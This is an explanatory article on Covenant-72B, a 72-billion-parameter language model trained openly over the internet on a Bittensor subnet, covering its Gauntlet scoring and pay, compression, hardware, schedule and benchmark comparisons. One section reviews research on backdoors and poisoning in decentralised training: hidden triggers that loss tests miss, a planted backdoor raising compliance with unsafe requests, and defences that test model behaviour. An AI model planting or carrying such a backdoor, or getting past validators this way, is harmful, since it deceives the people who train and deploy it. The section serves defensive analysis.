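LossScores vary widely from round to round, even for a peer that does the same work every time. The order of peers within a round is more reliable, and those that process more text tend to come out ahead. So the validator picks a random group of peers each round, ranks them by LossScore and enters the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for games with many players. Like a chess rating, the resulting LossRating allows a comparison between two peers that have never met in the same round. The final score combines it with the data test:

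PeerScore = μ × LossRating

Because the two are multiplied, a copier with an excellent LossRating and a μ of zero scores zero.

Lidin and colleagues simulated three peers to test the rating. One processed the standard 400,000 tokens per round, one processed 800,000, and one paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. Their LossScores fluctuated, but the peer that processed 800,000 tokens soon had the highest rating and the one with the outdated model had the lowest. The simulation tested how the rating responds to extra work and outdated models, but it didn't include a peer that was trying to cheat.

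To turn scores into pay, the validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's, squares the results and divides each by the total:

share of pay = (PeerScore − lowest)² / Σ (PeerScore − lowest)²

Suppose that, after the subtraction, one peer scores 10 and ten others score 1 each. If pay were proportional to score, the first peer would earn as much as the other ten combined. Squaring the scores instead gives it 10² = 100 units and the others 10 × 1² = 10 in total. An operator with ten GPUs should therefore earn more by running one strong peer than ten weak ones, which also leaves the validator with fewer peers to test. The size of the advantage depends on the ratings, since doubling the hardware doesn't necessarily double the score.

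This design favours large contributors over small ones. The lowest-scoring peer gets nothing, and Learn Bittensor warned newcomers to the early subnet that anyone running only the default software would lose their place. The best peers could earn up to 28 TAO a day at that time, according to the same guide.

The validator posts the shares on the blockchain as weights. Learn Bittensor's *Weights* explains that a miner with twice the weight of another receives about twice the reward. The TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that the subnet burned half of its budget for miners during the 72-billion-parameter run instead of paying it to peers.

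### Choosing whose updates enter the model

A peer can earn something without influencing the model. The first version of Gauntlet averaged only the updates from the 15 highest-scoring peers into the model, weighting them equally. The validator ran the checks that took little compute on those 15 every round, so that it could quickly replace any peer that dropped out or fell behind.

Pay depends on the combined scores of several validators, but in practice one validator decided which updates went into the model. For simplicity, Lidin and colleagues let the validator with the highest stake supply the list of selected peers, as well as the checkpoints from which new or restarting peers loaded the model. (Bittensor counts stake mainly in the subnet's own coin, with TAO at a steep discount.) A peer could average a different set of updates, but its model would then differ from the validator's,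 so it would fail the synchronization check and its pay would fall. The designers wrote that future versions could decentralize this decision too.

The Covenant run kept this arrangement, at least for checkpoints. Templar reported that the validator with the largest stake, "or the most trustworthy one", handled them, and that this validator was sometimes unstable because a model this large could exhaust its memory. When that happened, peers could fall out of sync through no fault of their own. The team made the validator more robust and revised the reward rules.

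### The first live test

Templar AI first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, with no control over who joined. According to Learn Bittensor, a round lasts 84 seconds, or seven Bittensor blocks, so the run would have taken about 19 days. It used DeMo, an earlier relative of SparseLoCo in which peers exchange compressed updates after every training step. The validators could test five peers per round.

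For comparison, the team trained a model of the same size with ordinary AdamW, using 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens per step. In the tests below, a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), or answers practical questions about physical objects (PIQA) or school science questions (ARC-Easy). Scores are percentages.

| Model | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
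|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open run with Gauntlet | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW baseline | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| Earlier DeMo model, different text | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

The open run and the baseline performed equally well, since differences of half a point are within the noise of such tests. That is a good result for a model trained by strangers, but the comparison is per training step, and nobody knows how much text the peers processed. If it was 200 billion tokens, they used two thirds more than the baseline to reach the same scores. The earlier DeMo model is a poor comparison because its developers trained it on different text.

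The open run's loss fell faster than the baseline's during the first half of training. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the incentives worked, and that peers were processing extra text or tuning their settings to lower the loss immediately. Because peers are paid for improvement in the current round, they can gain from tuning that lowers the loss at once but slows later progress, such as cutting the learning rate early. The final scores show no obvious harm from this.

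The experiment doesn't show how much Gauntlet contributed to the result, because there was no open run without it. The Christmas Day attack suggests that an open run without good defences wouldn't last long.

### What changed for 72 billion parameters

The largest change was the move from DeMo to SparseLoCo, which also altered the protection against oversized updates. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, peers divided each update by its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so all 15 counted equally in the average. After averaging, they kept only the sign of each entry, so no parameter could move by more than the learning rate in one round.

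The size of the updates matters in SparseLoCo because it doesn't reduce the average to signs. In the Covenant-72B report, Lidin and colleagues say they scaled each submission relative to the median norm. Suppose 19 peers send updates with a norm of 1 and the twentieth sends one with a norm of 1,000. In a plain average, the twentieth update would contribute 50 and the others together at most 0.95. Scaling it to the median, which is still 1, reduces its contribution to 0.05. The mean norm would be a poor reference because the bad update would raise it to about 51.

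The limit on contributors rose from 15 to 20. On average, about 24 peers submitted updates and 17 had theirs included in the model, so the validator was rejecting some submissions even when places were free. According to the report, a peer received a negative score if its update helped more on random text than on its assigned text. This may be a shorter statement of the old rule, since the sign formula already gives −1 in such a round.

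### The limits its designers concede

Lidin and colleagues name two remaining risks. A peer might do harm that the scores don't detect, or it might send one damaging update before its score falls.

The second risk is that a peer selected for its good record could do a fair amount of damage before it is next tested. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, a validator tested five peers per round while 15 updates entered the model. At least ten of the 15 were therefore accepted because of their senders' earlier work, without a loss test by that validator. If each of the roughly 200 GPUs that Learn Bittensor mentions had been a separate peer, the validator would have tested each one about once every 40 rounds, which is a little under an hour.

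In the designers' experience, limiting the size of updates greatly reduced the impact of faulty and hostile peers, but it doesn't restrict an update's direction. Other systems commonly defend against bad updates by taking the median of all the contributions to each parameter, which discards outliers. That wouldn't work with SparseLoCo, because each peer sends only one entry in 64. If 20 peers choose their entries independently, about three quarters of the entries that any one of them sends will not be sent by any other peer in that round. The median for nearly every parameter would be zero, and the model would stop learning.

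The guide Learn Bittensor claims that AI training tolerates only about 5 to 7.5% bad contributions, while Bitcoin tolerates a dishonest minority of up to 49%. It gives no evidence for the training figure, which would mean about one bad peer among 15 or 20.

### What a loss test can't detect

The other risk, a backdoor, is harder to reduce. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. LossScore is an average over ordinary text, so a backdoor doesn't affect it if the trigger isn't in the validator's sample. Testing on more ordinary text wouldn't help much, because an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs. The data-assignment test doesn't rule out backdoors either, because a peer can train properly on its assigned text and still add one.

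A loss test is a good defence against ordinary sabotage. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) studied training in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers and trusted verifiers monitor the signals passing between them. Across more than 75 attack setups, their method was best at catching the attacks that raised the loss most. It sometimes missed weaker attacks, but they argue that these have a negligible effect on training. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) proposes tracing high losses back to individual miners. Bad miners stand out clearly in its simulation, which assumes that a bad miner raises the loss by 10%. Both approaches rely on the attacker wanting to spoil the model, but someone planting a backdoor wants training to succeed.

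*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant could plant a backdoor in a model while barely changing its validation loss. The attacker held a quarter of the layers of a 1-billion-parameter model that the group was fine-tuning on financial conversations. With the trigger present, the model complied with 94% of unsafe requests, compared with 20% for a model fine-tuned without the attack. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the requests.

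A backdoor doesn't need much text, either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text containing a fixed number of poisoned documents. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. A Covenant peer processed 28 times as many tokens in one round.

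These experiments don't show that planting a backdoor in Covenant-72B would have been easy. None of them used SparseLoCo, in which a peer sends only a small part of its update each round and the others average it with updates from up to 19 other peers. Souly and colleagues also found that a backdoor slowly weakened during further training on clean text, and their largest model was less than a fifth of Covenant-72B's size. Attackers can also poison models trained in a single data center by publishing documents on the public web, where most of the training text comes from. Open participation gives them an additional, more direct route.

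Averaging a poisoned contribution with honest ones doesn't reliably remove its effect. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) had 16 participants fine-tune a chat model by training adapters, which are small add-ons to a fixed model, and averaging them with their neighbours' adapters. One participant trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger. The worst-affected honest participant never saw a poisoned example, but its model refused as many as 78% of such requests, compared with 5% when there was no attacker. There was almost no sign of the attack during the first twelve rounds.

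Their defence tests each adapter's behaviour instead of its loss. Participants prompt each adapter they receive, check how readily it copies a refusal shown to it as an example, and pool their findings. This cut the attack's average success among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, while rejecting no more than 4.7% of honest adapters. The defence requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest, and it looks specifically for refusals. A model in the middle of pre-training doesn't yet answer or refuse requests, so a validator on Subnet 3 would need different tests.

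Checking is easier when participants share text that others can read. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies decentralized reinforcement learning in which participants exchange the answers their models write. It reports that an attacker could corrupt more than 60% of honest models' answers within 20 iterations, and that filters that examined the answers stopped most of the attacks, some completely. Covenant's peers exchanged compressed lists of numbers, which nobody can read that way. Strangers had no part in its later training on conversations, so the attacks on fine-tuning don't apply directly, but a backdoor from pre-training could have survived that stage. Covenant AI has published the model and several checkpoints, so outsiders can probe them for hidden behaviour if they have some idea what to look for.

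## Keeping the run going for months

Covenant AI had to keep the compression and scoring working for 6,190 rounds on machines it didn't own. It also needed enough contributors with suitable hardware at all times, and any of them could leave without notice.

### What it took to join

Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, and some brought more. The technical report uses the phrase "commodity internet" only for the links between sites. Enthusiastic coverage of the run can still give the impression that hobbyists trained the model. The TAO Daily, for example, described dozens of contributors with mixed hardware and unreliable internet connections.

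The B200 is a data-center chip. NVIDIA's DGX B200 server contains eight of them, has 1,440 GB of GPU memory, and draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, roughly what a dozen American homes use on average. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA “Blackwell” DGX B200 Listed* that the retailer Broadberry offered the server for $515,410.

Renting costs less up front, but prices vary a lot. Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price* lists Amazon's on-demand rate for an eight-B200 machine at $113.93 an hour in March 2026, or about $83,000 a month. A three-year commitment can lower this to as little as $49.22 an hour. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists reservations at $10.58 per B200 per hour, but only for a 72-B200 system. The wider rental market was cheaper than either. Digital Citizen reports just under $5 per B200 per hour in January 2026, or about $29,000 a month for eight.

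### Fitting the model into eight GPUs

The parameters are only a small part of what a peer has to store during training. These are the sizes at 32 bits per number:

| What the peer stores | Size | When the GPUs need it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 291 GB | Throughout the round |
| Gradient | 291 GB | During the inner steps |
| AdamW's two running averages | 582 GB | During the inner steps |
| Error-feedback store | 291 GB | At the end of the round |

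The total is 1,455 GB, slightly more memory than a DGX B200 has, even before counting intermediate results. Storing some of the numbers at 16 bits would help, but memory would still be tight.

Covenant AI's software splits everything in the table among the eight GPUs, so that each stores an eighth. To compute one layer, the GPUs send each other their parts of its parameters, do the calculation and discard the parts they received. They repeat this for all 80 layers, so each pass through the model moves about 145 GB at 16 bits. The links inside a DGX B200 carry up to 14.4 terabytes per second. A 1-gigabit internet connection would take nearly 20 minutes to move the data for one pass, so a peer's GPUs have to be close together.

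The software also keeps data out of GPU memory when the peer doesn't need it. During the inner steps, the error-feedback store stays outside the GPUs. At the end of the round, the software moves AdamW's averages out and the store in, so that the peer can work out what to send. It then swaps them back during the file transfer, which hides some of the delay. As a result, the GPUs never need more than 1,164 GB of the total at once.

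A peer also keeps a 291 GB copy of the round's starting parameters, which it needs to calculate the pseudo-gradient. Amazon's machine has about 2,200 GB of ordinary memory, enough for both this copy and the error-feedback store.

### Sending the updates through Cloudflare

The peers exchange files through R2, Cloudflare's storage service, and never connect to one another directly. Each peer uploads its 2 GB file to its own folder. The validator reads and scores the files and announces which ones it has selected, and all the peers download those.

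Because updates are stored on Cloudflare R2, a peer uploads its file once, however many others need it, and Cloudflare's network handles the copying. With about 17 selected files per round and 24 peers downloading them, downloads total around 800 GB per round, or 5 petabytes over the whole run. Peers behind firewalls can take part, and they don't all have to be online at the same time. The validator can inspect an update without anyone putting it on the blockchain, which couldn't hold files of this size. BlockEden.xyz (2026) also credits R2's timestamps with helping to prevent cheating, since they show when a file arrived.

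Every exchange depended on one company, Cloudflare. A long outage of its R2 storage service would have stopped all the peers at once, and Cloudflare could have closed their accounts. After the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run, Learn Bittensor acknowledged that model storage was still centralized and mentioned plans to distribute it, but the 72-billion-parameter run still used R2.

Covenant AI converted the training text into tokens beforehand and hosted it on object storage too. Peers downloaded their portions ahead of time. This was a much smaller load, because a peer's text for one round takes about 47 MB at four bytes per token.

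### A deliberately ordinary model

Covenant-72B is a transformer that follows the design of Meta's Llama 3. Each layer uses attention to combine information from each token and the tokens before it, then processes each token separately. The 64 attention heads pick out different information from the earlier text, and they share some of their stored results in groups of eight to save memory when the model is in use.

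During pre-training the model could process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 English words. Llama 2, from 2023, could process twice as many. The conventional design was partly deliberate, because Templar wanted a model that people could compare with large open models trained in data centers. Its main comparison was K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, which has public checkpoints from many stages of training.

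Nearly all the text, about 1.09 trillion tokens, came from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web pages. Each peer processed 192 passages, or about 393,000 tokens, per inner step. Peers' portions of the text could overlap, so the total may count some passages more than once.

### Seventy IDs, about 17 peers at a time

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs included, out of a maximum of 20. At eight GPUs per peer, about 195 GPUs would be working and 135 would be affecting the model. The true numbers were somewhat higher because some peers had more than eight GPUs. Clark's estimate of around 160 GPUs corresponds to a full set of 20 peers with eight each.

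About 31% of the submitted updates therefore never entered the model. Some of this waste was intentional. Covenant AI set the rewards to keep a few more peers than places, so that a spare could quickly replace any peer that dropped out.

The figure of 70 contributors counts every ID that the blockchain recorded as taking part at any point in the run, including those that left early. If the work were divided evenly, each ID would have done about 1,500 rounds, or 22 days of training.

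An ID doesn't necessarily correspond to one person either. IDs on a Bittensor subnet can pass from one owner to another, so Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants. But an owner can also register several IDs, though Gauntlet's pay formula discourages it. The number of separate people or companies could therefore be higher or lower than 70.

### Two changes to the schedule

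Fewer peers took part than planned, so each round covered less text. Covenant AI was lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve whose length it had chosen in advance, and the rate would have reached its minimum before the model had trained on the planned number of tokens. Processing 1.2 trillion tokens would take about 5,090 rounds with 20 peers and about 6,020 with an average of 16.9.

Around inner step 80,000, the team responded by holding the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps and then letting it fall as before. That added 450 rounds, or about a week of training.

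Another problem appeared around inner step 110,000, when the loss and several other measures began to level off. Lidin and colleagues describe this as late in training, but the run's 6,190 rounds of 30 steps total 185,700 steps, so step 110,000 was about 59% of the way through. They reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, so that each round moved the shared model about two thirds as far, and found that this helped.

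A likely reason is that the updates had become noisy relative to the remaining progress, and smaller steps reduce the effect of that noise. Developers lower the ordinary learning rate towards the end of training for the same reason. But it is hard to say how much the change contributed without a second run that kept the rate at 1.

It also had a side effect on error feedback. A peer removes from its store everything it has sent, including the 35% that is no longer applied to the model, so that part is lost unless the peer computes the same update again in a later round.

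### Annealing, then training for conversation

For the last 90 rounds, about 32 hours of training, Covenant AI switched to better text. It raised the learning rate again and then brought it down quickly. This phase, called annealing, used about 14.2 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the total:

| Type of text | Share |
|---|---|
| Instructions and responses | 27% |
| Ordinary web text, as in the main phase | 25% |
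| Synthetic web text | 20% |
| Code | 15% |
| Mathematics | 13% |

The web text was meant to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned. The instruction data prepared it for fine-tuning, so even the "base" model had some practice at answering requests. Annealing raised the model's score on a broad knowledge test but slightly lowered its scores on most of the easier ones.

Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model on its own, outside the open network. The data included ordinary chat, code, mathematics, science and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools. The team kept only conversations with at least two messages and left out reasoning examples, which teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

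The team fine-tuned the model in two stages because it had previously trained on at most 2,048 tokens at a time. The first stage ran for 36,500 steps, each using 256 conversations of up to 4,096 tokens. The peak learning rate was 0.000005, a twenty-fourth of the peak in pre-training, so that fine-tuning would adjust the model without overwriting what it had learned. The team had set the learning-rate schedule for one and a half passes through the data but ended the stage after about two thirds of one pass.

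The second stage doubled the limit to 8,192 tokens and mixed in 20% ordinary web text, again to prevent forgetting. The learning rate started close to its value at the end of the first stage and fell to zero over 20,500 steps. If this stage also used 256 examples per step, the average example across both stages was only about 1,000 tokens long. After the second stage, the model could accept longer conversations, but it had probably been trained on fairly few of them.

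### Checking the days and the tokens

At 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchange per round, 6,190 rounds take about 91 days. The run began on 12 September 2025, so without interruptions it would have finished around 12 December. It ended sometime between December and early February 2026. Fine-tuning was almost done by late February, according to The TAO Daily's *TGIF #26*, and the site's index page *Covenant* lists a discussion of the model's launch on 10 March.

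If pre-training continued until early February, it took around 145 days. That would mean either that rounds averaged about 34 minutes instead of 21, or that the run was stopped for nearly eight weeks in total. The validator crashes and synchronization problems that Templar described in the autumn could explain some of the lost time, but there is no published breakdown.

Renting eight GPUs for each of an average of 24.4 active peers would have cost about $2.1 million over 91 days at January's market rate, or $6.1 million at Amazon's on-demand price. Over about 145 days, the lower figure would rise to $3.4 million. These are rough estimates, because peers with long contracts or their own machines would have paid different amounts.

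The number of tokens doesn't quite add up either:

16.9 peers × 192 passages × 2,048 tokens × 30 steps × 6,190 rounds ≈ 1.23 trillion

Lidin and colleagues report about 1.1 trillion tokens, which is 11% less and corresponds to an average of 15.1 peers. The higher figure is closer to the original target of 1.2 trillion, which also appears on Covenant AI's mid-run model card, *Covenant72B*. The TAO Daily gave roughly 1.2 trillion when pre-training finished.

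Templar says that it reduced its estimates to allow for failed uploads, which could explain the lower figure. But the average of 16.9 already excludes peers whose updates didn't enter the model, so it isn't clear why a further reduction of 11% would be necessary. The gap is wider in the annealing phase, where the same calculation gives 17.9 billion tokens compared with the reported 14.2 billion. Participation may have fallen towards the end, which would explain the gap in that phase but not the rest.

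### Letting smaller machines take part

Peers needed such expensive hardware because each had to hold the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* points out that training with full copies, as Templar does, requires servers with several GPUs when the model is large, which rules out most potential contributors.

IOTA, which the company Macrocosmos designed for another Bittensor subnet, divides the model's layers among the miners instead. Each miner computes its own layers and passes the results, called activations, to the miner with the next layers. The miners then pass gradients back in reverse order.

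The difficulty is the amount of traffic. For a model with Covenant-72B's dimensions, the activations from one inner step come to 6.4 GB at 16 bits. Uploading them at 110 megabits per second would take almost eight minutes, while a Covenant peer computes the whole step in 40 seconds. Miners also can't wait until the end of a round to send the activations, because the next layers can't start without them.

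IOTA narrows the model at each handover point, so miners send up to 128 times less data than they would at 32 bits. That would reduce the upload to about seven seconds. In preliminary tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, narrowing did little harm to training. But those tests used at most 400 million tokens, an amount Covenant's peers processed in two rounds.

IOTA could let more people join, but it also relies more heavily on central coordination. An orchestrator assigns the layers, decides when miners merge their work and monitors the process. Validators check a miner by repeating part of its calculations and comparing the results, so miners cannot improve the training method themselves, whereas Gauntlet lets them.

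Covenant AI has been working on a mixed approach, described in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Well-equipped peers stay as they are, while smaller contributors form groups that each act as one SparseLoCo peer. Members of a group hold successive parts of the model and compress the activations they pass on. They multiply each token's activations by a fixed random matrix to get a shorter list of numbers, and the next member uses the same matrix to reconstruct an approximation of the original activations.

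They tested this with the model in four parts. Sending an eighth as many numbers between the parts raised the loss at every size:

| Model size | Without compression | With every peer compressing |
|---|---|---|
| 178 million | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| 512 million | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| 1 billion | 2.75 | 2.91 |

Obeidi and colleagues describe the result at 1 billion parameters as consistent with the smaller models, but the penalty more than doubles from the first row to the last. The largest model also trained on shorter passages and with only two copies, so its size may not be the cause. Still, the trend is not encouraging for a method that would have to work at 70 billion parameters.

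Mixing peers that compressed their activations with peers that didn't helped a little. When only half of them compressed, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.82. Training it on 20% more text lowered the loss to 2.75, almost level with the uncompressed version.

Obeidi and colleagues simulated a 70-billion-parameter model split into four parts and estimated that the GPUs would be busy more than 97% of the time on links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. That looks optimistic at 100 megabits per second for a group as fast as a Covenant peer, because sending one inner step's activations would take 64 seconds even after compression, longer than the 40 seconds of computing. A group with slower GPUs would be less limited by the network, but it would also contribute less.

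By late February 2026, Templar was planning to expand with mixed clusters of this kind, according to The TAO Daily. Splitting Covenant-72B into four parts would reduce the requirement from eight B200s to about two, since each part would need around 291 GB. Using gaming cards with 24 GB of memory is a much more distant prospect, because it would take a chain of about 50, each holding fewer than two layers, and Obeidi and colleagues haven't tested a chain longer than four.

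## Measuring the finished model

A run can last 6,190 rounds and still produce a poor model. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B on seven standard multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Answer school science questions | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | The same, with questions that simple word-matching programs got wrong | 25% |
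| OpenBookQA | Combine a basic science fact with everyday knowledge | 25% |
| PIQA | Pick the practical way to do something with physical objects | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a passage | 25% |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to | 50% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% |

In these tests, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, usually after adjusting for the answers' lengths. The model doesn't write anything. The tests were zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples.

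### The models in the comparison

Two of the comparison models were also trained over the internet, but only by approved contributors. INTELLECT-1 was trained on 1 trillion tokens using DiLoCo with 8-bit exchanges, on up to 14 machines with eight Nvidia H100s each. Psyche Consilience was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of web text and code using DeMo, the method behind Templar AI's 1.2-billion-parameter run. Lidin and colleagues describe Consilience as an ongoing project and tested a checkpoint from its first run.

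The other two models come from data centers, where their developers trained them with AdamW in the ordinary way. K2 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama-2-70B, from 2023, on 2 trillion. Scores are percentages:

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
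| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beats both earlier internet-trained models on every test, but those models are weak. Consilience's MMLU score is what guessing would give, and INTELLECT-1's is only 8 points better. Meta's small Llama-2-7B, which Lidin and colleagues also tested, outscores both on all seven tests.

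The models trained in data centers are a harder test, and the results against them are mixed. Covenant-72B leads Llama-2-70B on MMLU and ARC-Easy, is about level on ARC-Challenge, and trails on the other four benchmarks. It leads K2 on MMLU and both ARC tests and trails on the same four. The simple average of the seven scores is 69.6 for Covenant-72B, 69.3 for K2 and 71.3 for Llama-2-70B.

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so chance can move a score by two points or more. MMLU has about 14,000, so its sampling error is less than half a point, but the score also depends on how the tester sets it up. Mai and Liang (2024) warned in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers often produce MMLU scores in inconsistent ways, which makes them hard to compare.

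Lidin and colleagues addressed much of this problem by retesting the published models under one protocol, but the baseline scores still changed between their own publications. K2's MMLU score was 63.9 on Covenant AI's mid-run model card and 65.5 in the final report. That 1.6-point difference is as large as Covenant-72B's final lead over K2. Llama-2-70B's WinoGrande score also rose by nearly 3 points, although the model hadn't changed.

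### How much came from the last 90 rounds

Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU dates entirely from annealing, the short last phase on better text. These are the scores on either side of it, from the largest gain to the largest loss:

| | Before annealing | After annealing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | +4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | +0.4 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | −0.3 |
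| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | −0.4 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | −0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | −0.8 |

Before annealing, the model was 3 points behind both K2 and Llama-2-70B on MMLU. Annealing, which used the last 1.3% of the training tokens, raised its score by 4.6 points. Its scores on the other benchmarks each changed by less than one point, and most of those changes could be noise.

The annealing took place on the open network, so the final score is a result of the run. The score is much weaker evidence for SparseLoCo, because a team with a data center could have annealed its own model in the same way. More than half of the annealing text was code, mathematics, and instructions with responses, while the main phase had used only web text. The learning rate also rose and fell during annealing, which can improve a model by itself.

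Instruction data may also have helped with the test's format, since a model that has seen many questions followed by answers may do better on multiple-choice exams without knowing more about the 57 subjects. The technical report doesn't mention checking the annealing data for test questions, either.

K2's weights are public, so someone could find out how much of the gain came from annealing by giving K2 the same last phase and testing it again. At 14.2 billion tokens, this would take about 1% of the computing used to train K2.

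An earlier comparison avoids the annealing problem. Covenant AI's mid-run card puts the two models side by side after 420 billion tokens each:

| | Covenant-72B at 420B tokens | K2 at 420B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.8 | 45.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| PIQA | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| HellaSwag | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| WinoGrande | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| MMLU | 47.5 | 50.0 |

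Covenant-72B was far ahead on the two ARC tests and slightly behind on most of the others. Templar had seen a similar pattern at the first checkpoint and took it as a sign that the run was matching the quality of centralized training.

That seems fair as a rough judgement, since a badly damaged model wouldn't keep up with K2. But exchanging updates less often shouldn't make a model 8 points better at school science. The lead more likely comes from the training text, which differed between the two models. If the text can move a score by 8 points, it can easily hide a loss of one or two points caused by the training method.

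### How much computing each model took

Developers usually estimate the computing for a training run with a simple rule:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to compute the gradient. The rule gives:

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Relative to Covenant-72B |
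|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 0.6 × 10²³ | 0.13 |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.6 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| K2 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.14 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.75 |

On these figures, Covenant-72B roughly matched K2 with 12% less computation. That estimate depends on the token count, though. If the peers processed 1.23 trillion tokens, as the average number of contributors implies, the total is 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is nearly the same as K2's.

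The rule also counts only the computation behind updates that entered the model, and about 31% of the submitted updates never did. If those updates took as much computation on average as the others, the network performed about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter more than K2 needed. This higher figure is closer to the total computation the contributors performed, while the lower one describes how efficiently the model learned from the updates it received.

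More computing doesn't guarantee a better model. Consilience used nearly five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on every test. The two models differed in both training text and method, so the scores alone don't show why Consilience did worse.

### The experiment that would settle it

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are not fully controlled. The models differ in training text, tokenizer, training recipe and length of training. Equal token counts can also represent different amounts of text, because a token usually covers more text when the vocabulary is larger. Covenant-72B's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, while Llama 2's has 32,000.

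The Covenant-72B team interprets its results a little unevenly. The team suspects that the data and recipes, not the infrastructure, are responsible for the scores where the model trails. For the scores where it leads, they point out that SparseLoCo also improved them over AdamW in small experiments. Both explanations could be true, but a difference in the data could explain the leads just as well.

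Isolating the effect of decentralization would require training the same 72-billion-parameter model twice. The second run would use the same text in the same order, the same tokenizer and the same annealing, but in one cluster, with a full exchange of gradients after every step. Each run would need its own well-tuned learning rate. The difference in loss would then measure how much worse SparseLoCo and the changing group of peers had made the model.

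Sarfi and colleagues consider this comparison impractical, and it would certainly be expensive. If each B200 sustained 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 40% of its ordinary rating, the second run would take about 148,000 GPU-hours. At the January 2026 market rate of just under $5 an hour, it would cost roughly $700,000, about a third of the lowest estimate for renting the peers' machines. Staff and a well-connected cluster would add to the cost.

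A smaller version would be far cheaper and still useful. By the same calculation, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens would cost around $12,000, or less than $25,000 for two runs. One of them could use the exact Covenant settings of 20 copies, 30 inner steps and 1.56% of entries sent. The result would still need extrapolating to 72 billion parameters, but from a model four times the size of the largest in the controlled tests so far.

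Those tests fill only part of the gap. In the largest, with 2 billion parameters, SparseLoCo came within 0.02 of ordinary training on the loss. The benchmark scores from that experiment were mixed:

| | Ordinary training | SparseLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.0 | 32.2 |
| PIQA | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| HellaSwag | 56.9 | 55.5 |
| WinoGrande | 56.6 | 58.6 |

The gains on the ARC tests, which Covenant-72B also leads, are well within the noise. The HellaSwag score fell by 1.4 points, which may be a real decline, but a 512-million-parameter model trained with SparseLoCo had scored slightly higher on it than one trained the ordinary way. Neither experiment included MMLU, so they can't support the claim that SparseLoCo improves MMLU scores.

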